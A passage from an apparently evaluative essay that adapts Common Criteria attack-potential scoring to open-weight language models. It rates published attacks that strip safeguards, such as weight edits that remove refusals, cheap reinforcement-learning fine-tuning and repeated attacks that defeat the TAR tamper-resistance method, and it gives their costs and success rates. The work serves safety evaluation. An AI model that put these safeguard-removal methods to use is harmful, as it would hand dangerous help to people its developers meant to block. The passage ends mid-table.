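Under the Common Criteria methodology, an evaluator with only a partial result has to consider how an attacker would get the rest. This can be hard, as Schindler explains in *When Should a Side-Channel Attack or a Fault Attack be Considered as Successful?* Papers on attacking a chip usually end with the whole secret key, but an evaluator may obtain only partial information, such as how many bits in some bytes of the key are ones, and then has to decide whether an attacker could exploit it efficiently. Schindler, who works at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, points to three cases in which attackers could exploit partial information by methods that were not obvious, so an evaluator can't dismiss a partial result just because the next step isn't apparent.

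A model that has stopped refusing is a partial result in the same sense. It may comply with a request and get the answer wrong. Dombrowski and colleagues try to account for this by multiplying two measurements:

effective dangerous capability ≈ compliance rate × accuracy on the knowledge test.

Multiplying a model's compliance rate by its accuracy on knowledge questions gives a single score. A model that complies with 4% of dangerous requests and answers 80% of the questions correctly scores 0.03. If removing its refusals raises compliance to 95% without changing its knowledge, it scores 0.76. The product is a better measure than compliance alone, but it still gives 0.25 to a fully compliant model that knows nothing and guesses every answer.

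Dombrowski and colleagues call the product a proxy and say it may overestimate the danger if models are worse at answering dangerous questions than harmless ones. A direct test would pair realistic dangerous requests with expert answers. They know of no such test, and publishing one could be a security risk.

A model that answers separate questions correctly may still be unable to guide someone through a long task in which one mistake spoils the rest. To meet the methodology's requirement, an evaluator would have to show the modified model completing a whole proxy task, or explain how a modifier could realistically complete the missing steps and include that effort in the score.

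### The reliability of automated judges

Researchers often have thousands of answers to grade, so they use another language model as a judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares such judges with people. Its data come from 100 harmful requests, four open-weight models and five ways of getting the models to comply, from simply asking to making up to 10,000 varied attempts per request. People rated 6,642 of the answers that the automated judge StrongREJECT had classified as harmful, using a scale from 1 (an explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 and above counting as harmful.

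The human raters found 1,437 of the 6,642 answers harmful, or 22%, and the other 5,205 harmless. The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers. Four other judges then graded a balanced set of 2,746 answers, half of them harmful, and many of their results were close to the 50% accuracy expected from guessing. One judge correctly graded 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to direct requests and 58% of a larger Gemma model's. Agreement among the judges did not guarantee accuracy either, since they were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong on several kinds of request.

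Errors of this kind inflate success rates because researchers usually count an attack as successful if a judge flags any one of its outputs. An attack that makes thousands of attempts gives the judge many chances to raise a false alarm. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after correction for false alarms. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged answers per request. If 22% of flagged answers are truly harmful and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one is harmful rises from 22% with one flagged answer to about 92% (1 − 0.78¹⁰) with ten. Judges tend to repeat their mistakes, though, so the real figure for ten is probably lower.

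The near-chance accuracy of judges in these results applies only to answers that StrongREJECT had already flagged, because people rated no others. That leaves out plain refusals, which judges would mostly get right, and any harmful answers that StrongREJECT missed. The attacks also changed the requests rather than the weights. When nearly every attempt fails, false alarms can outnumber real successes. A model stripped of its refusals complies most of the time, so a much larger share of its flagged answers should be real successes. Hossain and colleagues' finding that every model they tested could be tampered with, which also rests on StrongREJECT, is therefore probably sound, but small differences between defences are less reliable.

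The raters judged whether the model was trying to comply, not whether its answer was correct or would work, so malicious code that doesn't run could still count as harmful. Even the corrected success rates may therefore overstate how often an attacker gets useful help.

The lowest-scoring successful attack decides a Common Criteria rating, so errors in judging whether an attack succeeded matter more than they would in an average. Wrongly counting one 3-point attack as successful would put a resistant model in the Basic band, and missing one real success could leave a weak model with a high rating. Before recording a low-scoring attack as successful, an evaluator should have people who know the subject check the model's answers.

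### Cheaper alternatives and marginal risk

A model can be hard enough to modify to earn a high rating, yet that difficulty may protect hardly anyone. Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel (2020) observe in *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* that a reasonable attacker will probably prefer a completely different attack if it achieves the same objective more easily. If another model, a website or a textbook already gives the same dangerous help, making this model harder to modify does little to stop anyone from getting it.

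The objection is about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what people could already do. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* weighs the benefits of openness against marginal risk at each stage of risk management. Casper and colleagues think it is unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones.

Resistance and marginal risk are separate quantities, but the first helps to determine the second. Let *S* be the lowest score of any attack that meets the success criterion using the new model, and *B* the lowest score of any route that meets it without the new model. Before the release, an attacker needs *B*. Afterwards, the attacker needs whichever is smaller, so the release lowers the required effort by

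max(0, *B* − *S*).

If *B* is 12 and *S* is 30, the release makes nothing easier, and raising *S* to 40 would have no benefit for now. If *B* is still 12 but *S* is 3, the release lowers the required effort by 9 points. An evaluator needs both numbers to tell these cases apart and has to measure them against the same success criterion.

The alternatives also change. Berghoff and colleagues point out that if defenders block the easier route, the attacker may turn to one that had seemed too difficult. Suppose *B* and *S* are both 3 when a developer releases a model, because a poorly guarded closed service gives the same help. The release adds no risk by this measure. A year later the service's operator fixes the problem, and the next easiest route is rated 20 points. The route using the released model is still rated 3, and its developer can't recall the copies. A comparison made at release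 therefore can't establish how much harm the model may enable later.

Reporting only marginal risk would also let each developer cite the others' easily modified models as a reason not to protect its own, and *B* would stay low because nobody had raised *S*. Reporting resistance as well gives others a figure they can use when the alternatives change. On the day of release, however, marginal risk is the better guide to whether publishing the weights makes anyone more dangerous.

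## Turning the five factors into compute, data and skill

The standard attack potential table suits products that an attacker has to obtain, open up or reach over a network. A modifier already has the whole model on disk and instead spends effort on computing, training data and skilled work. The levels proposed below keep the published points and change only what each level means for a modifier, except for data, which the table does not include.

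### Access to the weights

Downloaded weights meet both Common Criteria conditions for unlimited access: there is no risk of detection and no shortage of samples. The modifier works on a private copy that sends nothing back to the developer, and replacing a ruined copy takes only the time to duplicate the file. Opportunity therefore scores 0 however long the work takes. An evaluator who considered only length of access would wrongly give a two-month modification 10 points, even though keeping a file for two months is no harder than keeping it for a day.

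Ruiz Gualda argued in *The public domain and the CEM attack potential mismatch* (2009) that an evaluation laboratory finds it difficult to compete with attackers who have free access to a product and knowledge of it. An open-weight model is an extreme case, since any number of people can work on it for years while the evaluator has a deadline.

Partial releases are harder to rate. Casper and colleagues describe split deployment, in which users hold some of a model's layers and the developer's server runs the rest. A modifier has to reconstruct the missing layers or keep sending requests to the server, where the developer might notice. Opportunity could score 1, 4 or 10 points, depending on how much access the attack takes. Casper and colleagues say researchers don't yet understand well how the share of hidden layers affects the difficulty of reconstructing them. They treat split deployment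 as a possible step towards a full release. Once that happened, opportunity would drop to 0 and the earlier rating would no longer apply.

A modifier who rents computers also risks being noticed by the company that owns them. This risk concerns access to the hardware rather than the model, so it belongs under equipment.

### Knowledge of the model

The four published levels of knowledge carry over with little change.

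| Level | Points | What the modifier needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 0 | The weights, the model's architecture and anything the developer has published about training |
| Restricted | 3 | Documents the developer shares with outside testers under a non-disclosure agreement |
| Sensitive | 7 | Training data or methods that only certain teams at the developer can see |
| Critical | 11 | Details known to a few individuals, such as a secret phrase that unlocks a hidden ability |

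The level assigned for knowledge of the target depends on what the attack requires the modifier to know. Even a fully secret training process adds no points if the modifier can succeed without knowing it. Removing trained refusals generally takes only the weights and public methods.

Secret information is more likely to matter for recovering knowledge that the developer filtered out. OpenAI filtered hazardous biological material from gpt-oss's training data, and Wallace and colleagues think that further training on similar material might raise the model's abilities more than their own method did. A modifier with OpenAI's list of the removed documents would know exactly what to restore, and that list would probably count as sensitive. A modifier without the list could search the public literature for similar material, which would take more time and more knowledge of biology. The evaluator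 has to score both routes and use the lower total. The gain from either might be small, since Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, an OpenAI model trained without the same reduction in biology data.

The knowledge factor is hard to rate when developers run the experiments themselves. Wallace and colleagues used internal biology datasets and the same training software that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models. Knowledge would score 7 if their result depended on internal information about gpt-oss, and 0 if an outsider could have done as well with public material. Seven points can move an attack from Enhanced-Basic (13) to High (20), and an evaluator can't tell from the experiment alone which score is right. The evaluator would have to repeat it without the internal material or explain why the material made no difference. The training software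 could also count as bespoke equipment, because Common Criteria can treat a tool with restricted distribution that way. The evaluator should count it under equipment or knowledge, but not both.

### Machine learning skill and subject skill

A modifier may need two unrelated kinds of skill. Training a model takes knowledge of machine learning, while choosing the training material and checking the results may take knowledge of biology or computer security. Wallace and colleagues note that building some of their biology datasets probably took more expertise than a novice has.

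ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025) defines levels of expertise within domains such as cryptography, software attacks and reverse engineering. An expert can create new techniques or adapt complex ones to a new product, while a proficient attacker can only adjust parameters as a tool's user manual describes.

In machine learning, a layman could run a finished program by following instructions. A proficient person could fine-tune a model with public tools and change the tools' settings. An expert could design a new training method when a defence blocks the public ones. In biology, a proficient person could find and understand relevant papers, while an expert could write original training examples and recognise a subtly wrong answer.

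The published table can hold only one value, normally the higher of the two levels. Only experts in strictly different fields can count as "multiple experts".

| Machine learning | Biology | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Proficient | Layman | 3 |
| Proficient | Proficient | 3 |
| Expert | Layman | 6 |
| Expert | Proficient | 6 |
| Layman | Expert | 6 |
| Expert | Expert | 8 |

A machine learning expert working alone, one helped by a biology graduate, and a biologist who has never trained a model all get 6 points. A developer who states only the points leaves readers to guess which of these it had in mind, so it should also state the modifier's skill levels in machine learning and biology.

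Machine learning and biology are clearly different fields. It is less clear whether an expert in reinforcement learning and an expert in running large computing clusters would count as multiple experts. They often have separate jobs, but their knowledge overlaps much more than that of a cryptographer and a specialist in hardware manipulation, the pair Common Criteria gives as its example. Treating them as one field seems closer to the rule's purpose. The choice changes the score by only two points, but that can be enough to change the band.

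Help from AI systems can stand in for some of either skill, so a rating of expertise needs a date.

### Elapsed time

Elapsed time for a modifier covers everything from studying the safeguard to testing the finished model. Papers often report only how long the final training run took, but data preparation and trial runs may take much longer.

The evaluator's own working time is a poor guide to how long an attack would take. ENISA notes that an evaluator is unlikely to spend more than three months attacking a smartcard, and asks evaluators to estimate the attack time instead. It accepts extrapolation beyond the time tested only if the evaluator has measurements to support it. For a model, these might be test scores from successive stages of training. Extrapolating from them is risky, because scores can level off before they reach the danger threshold.

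Smartcard evaluators can also dismiss an attack that takes too long to be useful. In ENISA's example, a week-long attack is useless against a card whose operator deactivates its keys within days of a reported loss, but even a year-long attack may be worthwhile against a card that holds keys shared across the whole system. An open-weight model is more like the second card, since nobody can deactivate the copies. A modifier may still give up on a long project because a newer model makes it pointless, but the developer can't count on that.

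Deciding which trial runs to count is harder. *A Few Steps Further* (2026), a study of how defences against harmful fine-tuning wear down, used 96 training runs of 3,375 steps each, or 324,000 steps. A modifier who already knew a working setting would need one run, while one who knew nothing might need many, though probably fewer than researchers comparing several defences. Elapsed time includes working out the attack, so the rating should count the runs a modifier would need to find a working setting, but not those made only for comparison. Doing the trial runs at the same time on separate machines would save time but not computing power.

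### Compute as equipment

In the published table, computing power falls under equipment. Hundreds of linked PCs count as specialised (4 points), and very expensive equipment can count as bespoke (7 points).

People train most AI models on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many calculations at once. One could count a single GPU in an ordinary computer as standard equipment, up to 500 rented GPUs as specialised, and anything larger as bespoke. The 500 limit is arbitrary, but it is close to the example of hundreds of PCs. "Multiple bespoke", worth 9 points, would require different types of bespoke equipment for separate steps, such as a large computing cluster for training and an automated laboratory for producing data. A second cluster of the same type wouldn't qualify.

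Modifiers' computing needs vary far more than these levels do. *Token Buncher* (2025), a study of harmful reinforcement learning and a defence against it, modified a model with 8 billion parameters in 55 minutes on two Nvidia H200 GPUs. The Korean journalist 정 (2026) reported in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* that an H200 rented for $4.56 an hour in early September 2026. At that price, the run would cost about $8. The adversary that OpenAI assumed for gpt-oss could spend at least $1 million, or about 120,000 times as much. Under the proposed levels, the two GPUs score 4 and the million-dollar cluster scores 7.

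An evaluator could reasonably rate the two GPUs as standard, since anyone with $8 can rent them, and the gap would then be seven points. But a $1 million cluster and a $1 billion cluster would both score 7 wherever the cut-offs were set, because both are very expensive.

### Trading chips for days

Computing work also combines two factors that the table scores separately. If *n* GPUs run for *t* hours each, the total *H* in GPU-hours is

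*H* = *n* × *t*.

A modifier who doubles *n* can halve *t*. At a fixed hourly price, the bill stays the same.

Suppose a modification needs 40,000 GPU-hours on H100s, an older Nvidia chip. At $2.74 per GPU-hour, a price from October 2026, the training costs about $110,000. The table below uses the proposed equipment levels and leaves out preparation time.

| GPUs rented | Training time | Points for time | Points for equipment | Sum |
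|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 years | 19 | 0 | 19 |
| 8 | 208 days | 19 | 4 | 23 |
| 32 | 52 days | 7 | 4 | 11 |
| 400 | 4 days | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 2,000 | 20 hours | 0 | 7 | 7 |

Every row describes the same training at the same price, but the sums run from 5 to 23. The evaluator has to use the lowest-scoring combination, so the correct sum is 5. If the work also needs an expert, which adds 6 points, the modification is rated Enhanced-Basic with 400 GPUs (11 points) and Beyond High with eight (29 points). A researcher who ran the experiment on eight GPUs and scored it as performed would greatly overstate the model's resistance.

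A job a thousand times larger would take 40 million GPU-hours and cost about $110 million. With 100,000 GPUs, it would take 17 days and score 4 for time and 7 for equipment, a total of 11. The thousandfold increase in compute adds six points, the same as the difference between a layman and an expert.

Training does not divide perfectly among any number of GPUs. If it did, a rich enough modifier could finish every job within a day, for 0 points on elapsed time and 7 on equipment, and compute could never contribute more than 7 points, whatever it cost. In practice, each step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so the steps have to run in order, and beyond some point extra GPUs barely shorten them. A modifier also needs time to prepare data and study the results. Elapsed time would still measure something useful if it covered only the work that more hardware cannot speed up.

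One remedy is to record total compute on its own scale, with one level for each tenfold increase:

level = the whole-number part of log₁₀ *H*.

The *Token Buncher* run, at just under two GPU-hours, is at level 0, the 40,000 GPU-hour job is at level 4, and the 40 million GPU-hour job is at level 7. Renting more GPUs for a shorter time doesn't change the level. The evaluator would then estimate elapsed time as the shortest schedule the modifier could arrange, and use the equipment factor for hardware that is hard to get for other reasons. These levels aren't points, so adding them to the existing total would require deciding how many points a tenfold increase in compute is worth.

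### Dollars and GPU-hours

Dollars are the easiest unit for readers to understand, but the amount of compute they buy keeps changing. *GISTBench* (2026), a benchmark paper, gives a rough price of $2 to $3 per H100-hour from specialist providers in May 2026, with the largest cloud companies typically charging more. 정 reports that the price on one trading platform rose from $2.69 to $3.28 in the month to early September.

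Prices can differ even within the same week. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares two measures from mid-October: an index of transactions at $2.74 and a median advertised price of $3.53. A budget of $1 million buys about 365,000 H100-hours at the first price and 283,000 at the second.

A public reference price would make conversions from budget to compute easier to check. *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October* (Dina, 2026) reported that the exchange operator CME would list futures on the rental prices of H100s and the newer B200s. A developer could then convert its assumed budget into GPU time using the reference price on a stated date.

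These price fluctuations are small compared with the vagueness of many stated budgets. "Seven figures" covers a tenfold range, from $1 million to just under $10 million, while the two October prices differ by 29%. On a scale with tenfold steps, a price change of that size rarely changes the level. Stating a budget in GPU-hours avoids the price problem, but the budget must also name the type of chip, because an hour on a B200 represents more computation than an hour on an H100. The clearest statement would give GPU-hours, chip type and the price used for conversion.

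It would also specify which work the total includes. *A Few Steps Further* reports no total of GPU-hours for its 96 runs, because the recorded training times leave out some of the work of generating answers, grading them and building the defences. It also states that its count of training tokens is not an estimate of total compute. Testing alone covered 2,016 saved versions of the models on 1,000 harmful prompts each, or about two million answers. A modifier needs much less testing than that, but must do enough to know that the modification has worked. A budget that covers only the final training run leaves out this testing and any failed attempts.

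### Data as a sixth factor

The table has no row for training data. Common Criteria says that other factors may apply to particular types of product, so adding a row for it would be consistent with the method.

At present, data counts only indirectly, through the time and expertise the modifier spends producing it. If two biologists spend three months writing examples, their work counts under those two factors. Someone else who downloads the finished examples gets no points for them, although the training is identical. This correctly measures each person's effort, but if a developer assumes that modifiers lack good data, readers can't examine that assumption separately from its assumptions about time and expertise.

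A separate entry could record three properties.

| Property | What to record | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | Number of examples or tokens | 5,000 questions with answers |
| Expert quality | The skill needed to write or check them | A graduate biologist checked every answer |
| Source | Public, synthetic or controlled | 4,000 public, 1,000 synthetic |

Synthetic data is material that another AI model has generated. Controlled data is material whose owner limits access, such as a company's private records.

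Wallace and colleagues used a mix of public, internal and synthetic data for biology. For cybersecurity they had 264 security puzzles. They say subject experts must carefully select the data for advanced abilities, and they describe their own data as fairly small and incomplete. For example, it covered cryptography puzzles well but contained no real cases of previously unknown software flaws. An adversary with better data might therefore get more out of the model than OpenAI did. OpenAI describes its assumed adversary roughly as able to collect in-domain data, which leaves open whether that data would be better than OpenAI's own.

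Removing refusals is much less demanding. *Token Buncher* used 4,000 harmful questions and *A Few Steps Further* used 9,000 training examples, both from the same public collection. These modifications used more data than OpenAI's cybersecurity training, but that data was less demanding on the other two properties because anyone can download the collection.

The reinforcement learning in *Token Buncher* used a scoring model instead of example answers, and that model had learned from a large collection of safe and unsafe answers. A modifier who downloads such a model benefits from all of that data but records only 4,000 questions. The entry should therefore name any existing model that supplies scores or examples.

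Controls on data could eventually give the source property firmer levels. More than 100 researchers have endorsed a call to prevent harmful uses of AI trained on biological data, as Bloomfield, Black and colleagues report in *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026). A proposed framework would sort pathogen data into five tiers by how much each type is likely to contribute to dangerous abilities. The framework is meant to keep most biological data open and protect only a narrow band, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026). If institutions adopted such tiers, a developer could state that it assumes modifiers have no access to data above a certain tier. The assumption would fail if that data leaked, but it would be clear which leaks mattered.

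Scoring data as a separate factor would be premature. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how far the need for training data holds modifiers back. A separate score could also count the same effort twice. For example, the two biologists' months of work are already counted under time and expertise. The existing bands assume five factors, so if controlled data could earn up to 11 points, as critical knowledge does, many attacks would move up a band even though no model had become harder to modify.

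Cryptographers face a similar problem when an attack uses several resources. *GAUGE* (2026), a framework for measuring cryptographic security, records each resource separately and applies weights afterwards. Its sample record is for an attack on ML-KEM-768, a standard method of establishing encryption keys. On a logarithmic scale, the attack's total is 186 if only the first resource is counted and about 318 if the second is counted too. *GAUGE* also requires every attack record to state where its figures come from. A developer could similarly record data now and decide how to weight it when there is better evidence.

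### How high a modification can score

With opportunity and knowledge both at 0, only three factors of the published table are left:

*S* = time + expertise + equipment.

Expertise can add at most 8 points and equipment at most 9, so *S* can't exceed the points for time plus 17. Time can add at most 19, so the highest possible score is 36, compared with 57 for products in general. The limit is lower for shorter attacks and higher for attacks that need some non-public knowledge.

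| Attack finished within | Knowledge 0 | Knowledge 1 | Knowledge 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 17, Moderate | 18, Moderate | 20, High |
| One week | 18, Moderate | 19, Moderate | 21, High |
| Two weeks | 19, Moderate | 20, High | 22, High |
| One month | 21, High | 22, High | 24, High |
| Two months | 24, High | 25, Beyond High | 27, Beyond High |
| Three months | 27, Beyond High | 28, Beyond High | 30, Beyond High |
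| No limit | 36, Beyond High | 37, Beyond High | 39, Beyond High |

If the attack needs only public knowledge, a modification that takes two weeks or less can rate no higher than Moderate, however many experts and machines it involves. A developer whose model is open to such a modification could claim AVA_VAN.3 at most. A modification that takes up to two months can rate no higher than High, which limits the claim to AVA_VAN.4. To claim AVA_VAN.5, the developer would need every successful modification to take more than two months.

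Most modifications would have to take longer still to reach Beyond High, because few use multiple experts and several types of bespoke equipment. A single expert with one type of bespoke equipment contributes 13 points, so the attack has to take more than three months to reach 25. A proficient person with specialised equipment contributes 7, so it has to take more than six months. A proficient person with standard equipment can't get above 22, even by working for years.

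The ceilings for two weeks and two months are both one point below the next band, so a one-point disagreement can change the rating. For example, an attack that depends on knowing some unpublished changes to a public model can receive an intermediate value for knowledge. Choosing 1 instead of 0 raises the two-week ceiling from Moderate to High and the two-month ceiling from High to Beyond High. With the full 3 points for restricted knowledge, even a one-day attack can reach High.

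Developers could therefore have a reason to publish less about how they train their models. Withholding details can raise a rating if the easiest attack depends on them, even though the safeguard is no stronger. The extra points would disappear as soon as somebody published the details, but copies of the model would still be in circulation.

The ceilings also work poorly when attackers can rent computing. A wealthy group that pays for thousands of GPUs to finish in ten days, with experts in machine learning and biology, scores 2 + 8 + 7 = 17 for time, expertise and equipment. An expert working alone for two months with a few rented GPUs scores 7 + 6 + 4 = 17. The first attack might cost a thousand times as much and be possible for only a handful of organisations. A developer that declares resistance to attacks below 17 would be treating the two attackers as equally capable.

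### Reading a stated budget through the table

OpenAI's description of its adversary is one of the most detailed any developer has published for an open-weight model, but it still leaves gaps in the table.

| Factor | What the description states | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Nothing | 0 to 19 |
| Expertise | Technical expertise and machine learning knowledge; subject skill unclear | 6 to 8 |
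| Knowledge | Nothing; an outsider would normally have public information | 0 |
| Opportunity | The weights are public | 0 |
| Equipment | Strong reinforcement learning infrastructure and a seven-figure compute budget | 7 |
| Data | Able to collect data in the relevant field | No points |

The total could be anywhere from 13 (Enhanced-Basic) to 34 (Beyond High), and nearly all of that range comes from elapsed time. The start-up Magic's policy, by contrast, gives its malicious actor three months, which fixes the elapsed-time value at 10.

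The translation therefore makes a developer state how long a modifier may work, whether subject experts take part and whether the modifier has inside information. This helps because readers of the original description could easily have assumed different answers. The translation is less precise about compute, which can differ a thousandfold within a single level, and it doesn't specify data unless the developer adds the extra entry. It also doesn't specify the number of people, because the points for time don't count labour.

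The table also rates one modifier at a time. Many people may try to modify a published model, and some attacks depend on luck, such as finding a training setting that works. If 200 groups try independently and each has a 1% chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. Before departing from the table because an attack on an open-weight model relies on luck, an evaluator should estimate how many people are likely to try it.

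## Published modification experiments, rated with the standard table

All the attacks rated so far were invented. The ratings below are for real experiments and use the unadjusted points from Common Criteria's evaluation handbook, *CEM:2022* (2022), with the GPU levels proposed earlier for equipment. An asterisk marks a value based on an assumption rather than a figure from the study.

Researchers seldom use the least demanding method to get a result, because they also want comparisons and repeat runs. Each score therefore estimates what a modifier would need to get the same result, not what the research project used. Opportunity scores 0 throughout because the modifier works on a private copy of the weights.

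### Removing trained refusals

*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* is mainly about defended models, but it also tests ordinary ones whose only safeguard is refusal training. The researchers edited the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, without any further training. They gave it harmful requests from three public collections and had an automated judge grade the answers. The share of requests that got a harmful answer rose from 13% to 85% on the first collection, from 5% to 97% on the second and from 7% to 97% on the third. On the first collection, the rate also rose for smaller Llama models, from 15% to 68% for one with 1 billion parameters and from 16% to 59% for one with 3 billion.

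These rates come from a search over 96 edited versions of the 8-billion-parameter model. The researchers counted a request as successful if any version gave a harmful answer, so the judge had 96 chances per request to mistake a harmless answer for a harmful one. A modifier who used only one version would have a lower success rate. But most of the search seems unnecessary. For two defended models in the same study, ten versions chosen after a trial on separate requests achieved, on average, 85% of the full search's success rate.

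| Factor | Basis | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Making and testing a few versions within a day | 0* |
| Expertise | Proficient: adjusting public tools | 3* |
| Knowledge | Public weights and public requests | 0 |
| Opportunity | Private copy | 0 |
| Equipment | One GPU in an ordinary computer | 0* |
| Total | Basic | 3* |

Three of the five values are assumptions, but the band doesn't depend on them. If the modifier needed two weeks and rented GPUs, the score would be 2 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 4 = 9, which is still Basic.

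The reinforcement learning run in *Token Buncher*, which cost about $8, is another route. A proficient person renting its two GPUs would score 3 for expertise and 4 for equipment, a total of 7. The evaluator uses the lower of the two totals, so the rating stays at 3. A developer who relies on trained refusals for a safety claim could not meet even AVA_VAN.1, the lowest level of vulnerability analysis.

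### A safeguard trained to resist tampering

Because refusal training is so easy to remove, researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning. One of the best known is TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues introduced in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). They first suppressed the hazardous knowledge in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then simulated short fine-tuning attacks of 64 steps each and adjusted the model's weights so that the attacks would fail.

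The paper assumes an adversary who has the weights and can fine-tune them within reasonable limits on compute, such as 500 steps. It assumes the adversary will not use a large fraction of the compute that went into the original training, because anyone with that much could train a model without safeguards. The threat model excludes clever prompting.

Tamirisa and colleagues tested the biology version of the safeguard with 26 fine-tuning attacks that differed in their data and settings. After the attacks, the model averaged 35.2% on the multiple-choice biology test described earlier, where guessing gives 25% and the undefended model scores 70.5%. Models protected by four other methods of suppressing knowledge scored between 61.3% and 66.0%. TAR also kept scores low after attacks in chemistry (27.1%, against 47.8% undefended) and cybersecurity (28.6%, against 46.4%). The biology version reduced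 accuracy on other subjects from 67.3% to 54.7%.

A Common Criteria rating depends on the easiest attack that succeeds, so an average over 26 attacks is the wrong statistic for it. An average of 35.2% could include a few attacks that recovered most of the knowledge, and Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that TAR was less robust to some kinds of fine-tuning. One kind reached 58.7% against a version of TAR that had not been trained against it. It reached only 29.7% after the researchers added it to the simulated attacks, but a developer can do this only for attacks they have thought of.

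In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) repeated three of the original attacks, each 1,000 steps long. They used TAR's code and settings and ran each attack five times, shuffling the training examples differently each time. The original paper had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and the third partly succeeded, scoring about 45%. In the repeat runs, the best result for each attack was above 60%, close to the undefended model's score, so a modifier could defeat the safeguard by trying again. Qi and colleagues also found that a small change in the training settings made the attacks succeed consistently.

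Tamirisa and colleagues traced part of the discrepancy to a fault in widely used software, which had overridden their random settings, so their tests reused data orderings from the safeguard's training. Their revised paper confirms that results vary at 1,000 steps, but reports consistent resistance for 500 steps against nearly all the attacks. According to Qi and colleagues, the original paper claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps.

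To rate the repeated attack, an evaluator has to estimate how long it takes. One run against TAR used at most 64,000 training examples. The largest attack in *Deep Ignorance* used about 160,000 on a slightly smaller model and took 17 hours on two GPUs. If the examples were of similar length, one run against TAR would take about 7 hours on two GPUs, and five runs in parallel would take the same time on ten GPUs.

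| Factor | Basis | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Five runs side by side, about 7 hours | 0* |
| Expertise | Proficient: running published code several times | 3* |
| Knowledge | Published weights and code | 0 |
| Opportunity | Private copy | 0 |
| Equipment | Ten rented GPUs | 4* |
| Total | Basic | 7* |

The score would be no higher if TAR had worked exactly as intended. In the TAR paper's comparison, an older method of suppressing knowledge began to fail in fewer than 20 steps. If the shortest successful attack on TAR had needed 1,000 steps, more than fifty times as many, it would still have taken less than a day on rented GPUs and scored 7. The elapsed-time factor rises only when an attack takes longer than a day, and most research on tamper resistance concerns much smaller differences in attack time.

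Qi and colleagues recommend that developers limit their claims to a stated threat, and compare this with the certification of safes. A TL-15 rating means a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. TAR's 500-step claim has the same form, since it covers a given tool up to a limit. But unlike a burglar, who risks getting caught by staying longer, a modifier can keep going or switch tools at no risk.

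In 2026, *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning* reported that simple attacks that required few resources and fell outside the assumed threat model raised success rates against such defences from under 10% to between 16% and 97%. An evaluator would have to consider these attacks, because Common Criteria covers any possible attack, whatever the method. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* similarly argues that robustness to harmful fine-tuning is only part of tamper resistance for open-weight models. A developer may still state a narrow claim, as the maker of a safe does, but the resulting score would then describe the model's resistance to one tool rather than its overall resistance.

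### Hazardous text left out of training

TAR is meant to lock away knowledge a model already has, while *Deep Ignorance* tests whether a model resists tampering better if it never learned the material. The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. For some models, they first removed documents containing terms associated with hazardous biology, about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. The filtered models knew much less about hazardous biology and showed no apparent loss of ability outside biology. Even without filtering, the models were weak, since the researchers trained them only until the unfiltered version could answer about half of the biology test.

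Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of that test's questions right, a flaw that affects any success criterion based on the test. The researchers therefore used two harder versions. One kept only the 868 questions that other models could not answer by looking at the options alone. In the other, the model judged each possible answer without seeing the alternatives.

The largest attack was 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens, from two passes through 24,453 biology documents. It took about 17 hours on two H200 GPUs (34 GPU-hours), which costs about $155 at September 2026 rental prices. A forum post, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, puts the cost at about $200.

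The filtered models withstood this attack better than models with safeguards added after training. *Deep Ignorance* describes their resistance as substantial and puts the improvement at more than a factor of ten. If a success criterion required the filtered model to regain the unfiltered model's knowledge, the attack would count as a failure. A failed attack gets no band, but evaluators can still score the effort:

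0 (time) + 3* (expertise) + 0 (knowledge) + 0 (opportunity) + 4 (equipment) = 7*.

The experiment shows that one kind of 7-point attack failed, but other 7-point attacks might succeed. *Deep Ignorance* likewise notes that its attacks set only a lower bound on what the models could be made to do. An attack ten times as long would take 340 GPU-hours and cost about $1,550. With twenty GPUs it could still finish in 17 hours, if the training divides well among them, and it would again score 7.

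Training data affects the score much more than training time does. *Deep Ignorance* used an existing collection of documents that researchers can apply to download. The collection is part of a set of data and tests that cost more than $200,000 to make, according to its makers. If a modifier without access had to spend three months assembling something similar with an expert biologist, the score would be 10 + 6 + 0 + 0 + 4 = 20, which is High. Thirteen points therefore depend on whether someone else has already assembled and shared the data. This comparison assumes that a better collection makes for a better attack, but *Deep Ignorance* says this relationship isn't well understood, at least for genuinely hazardous material.

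The filtered models could still use hazardous passages supplied with a question, though *Deep Ignorance* notes that a person able to find such a passage might have little need for the model. Adding circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of hazardous text, stopped models from using the passages. However, no model withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied passages.

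Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text with no hazardous content soon undid circuit breaking used on its own, but it did not change the filtered models' biology scores. The table below rates these attacks, all of which score 0 for knowledge and opportunity.

| Attack | Time | Expertise | Equipment | Total | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
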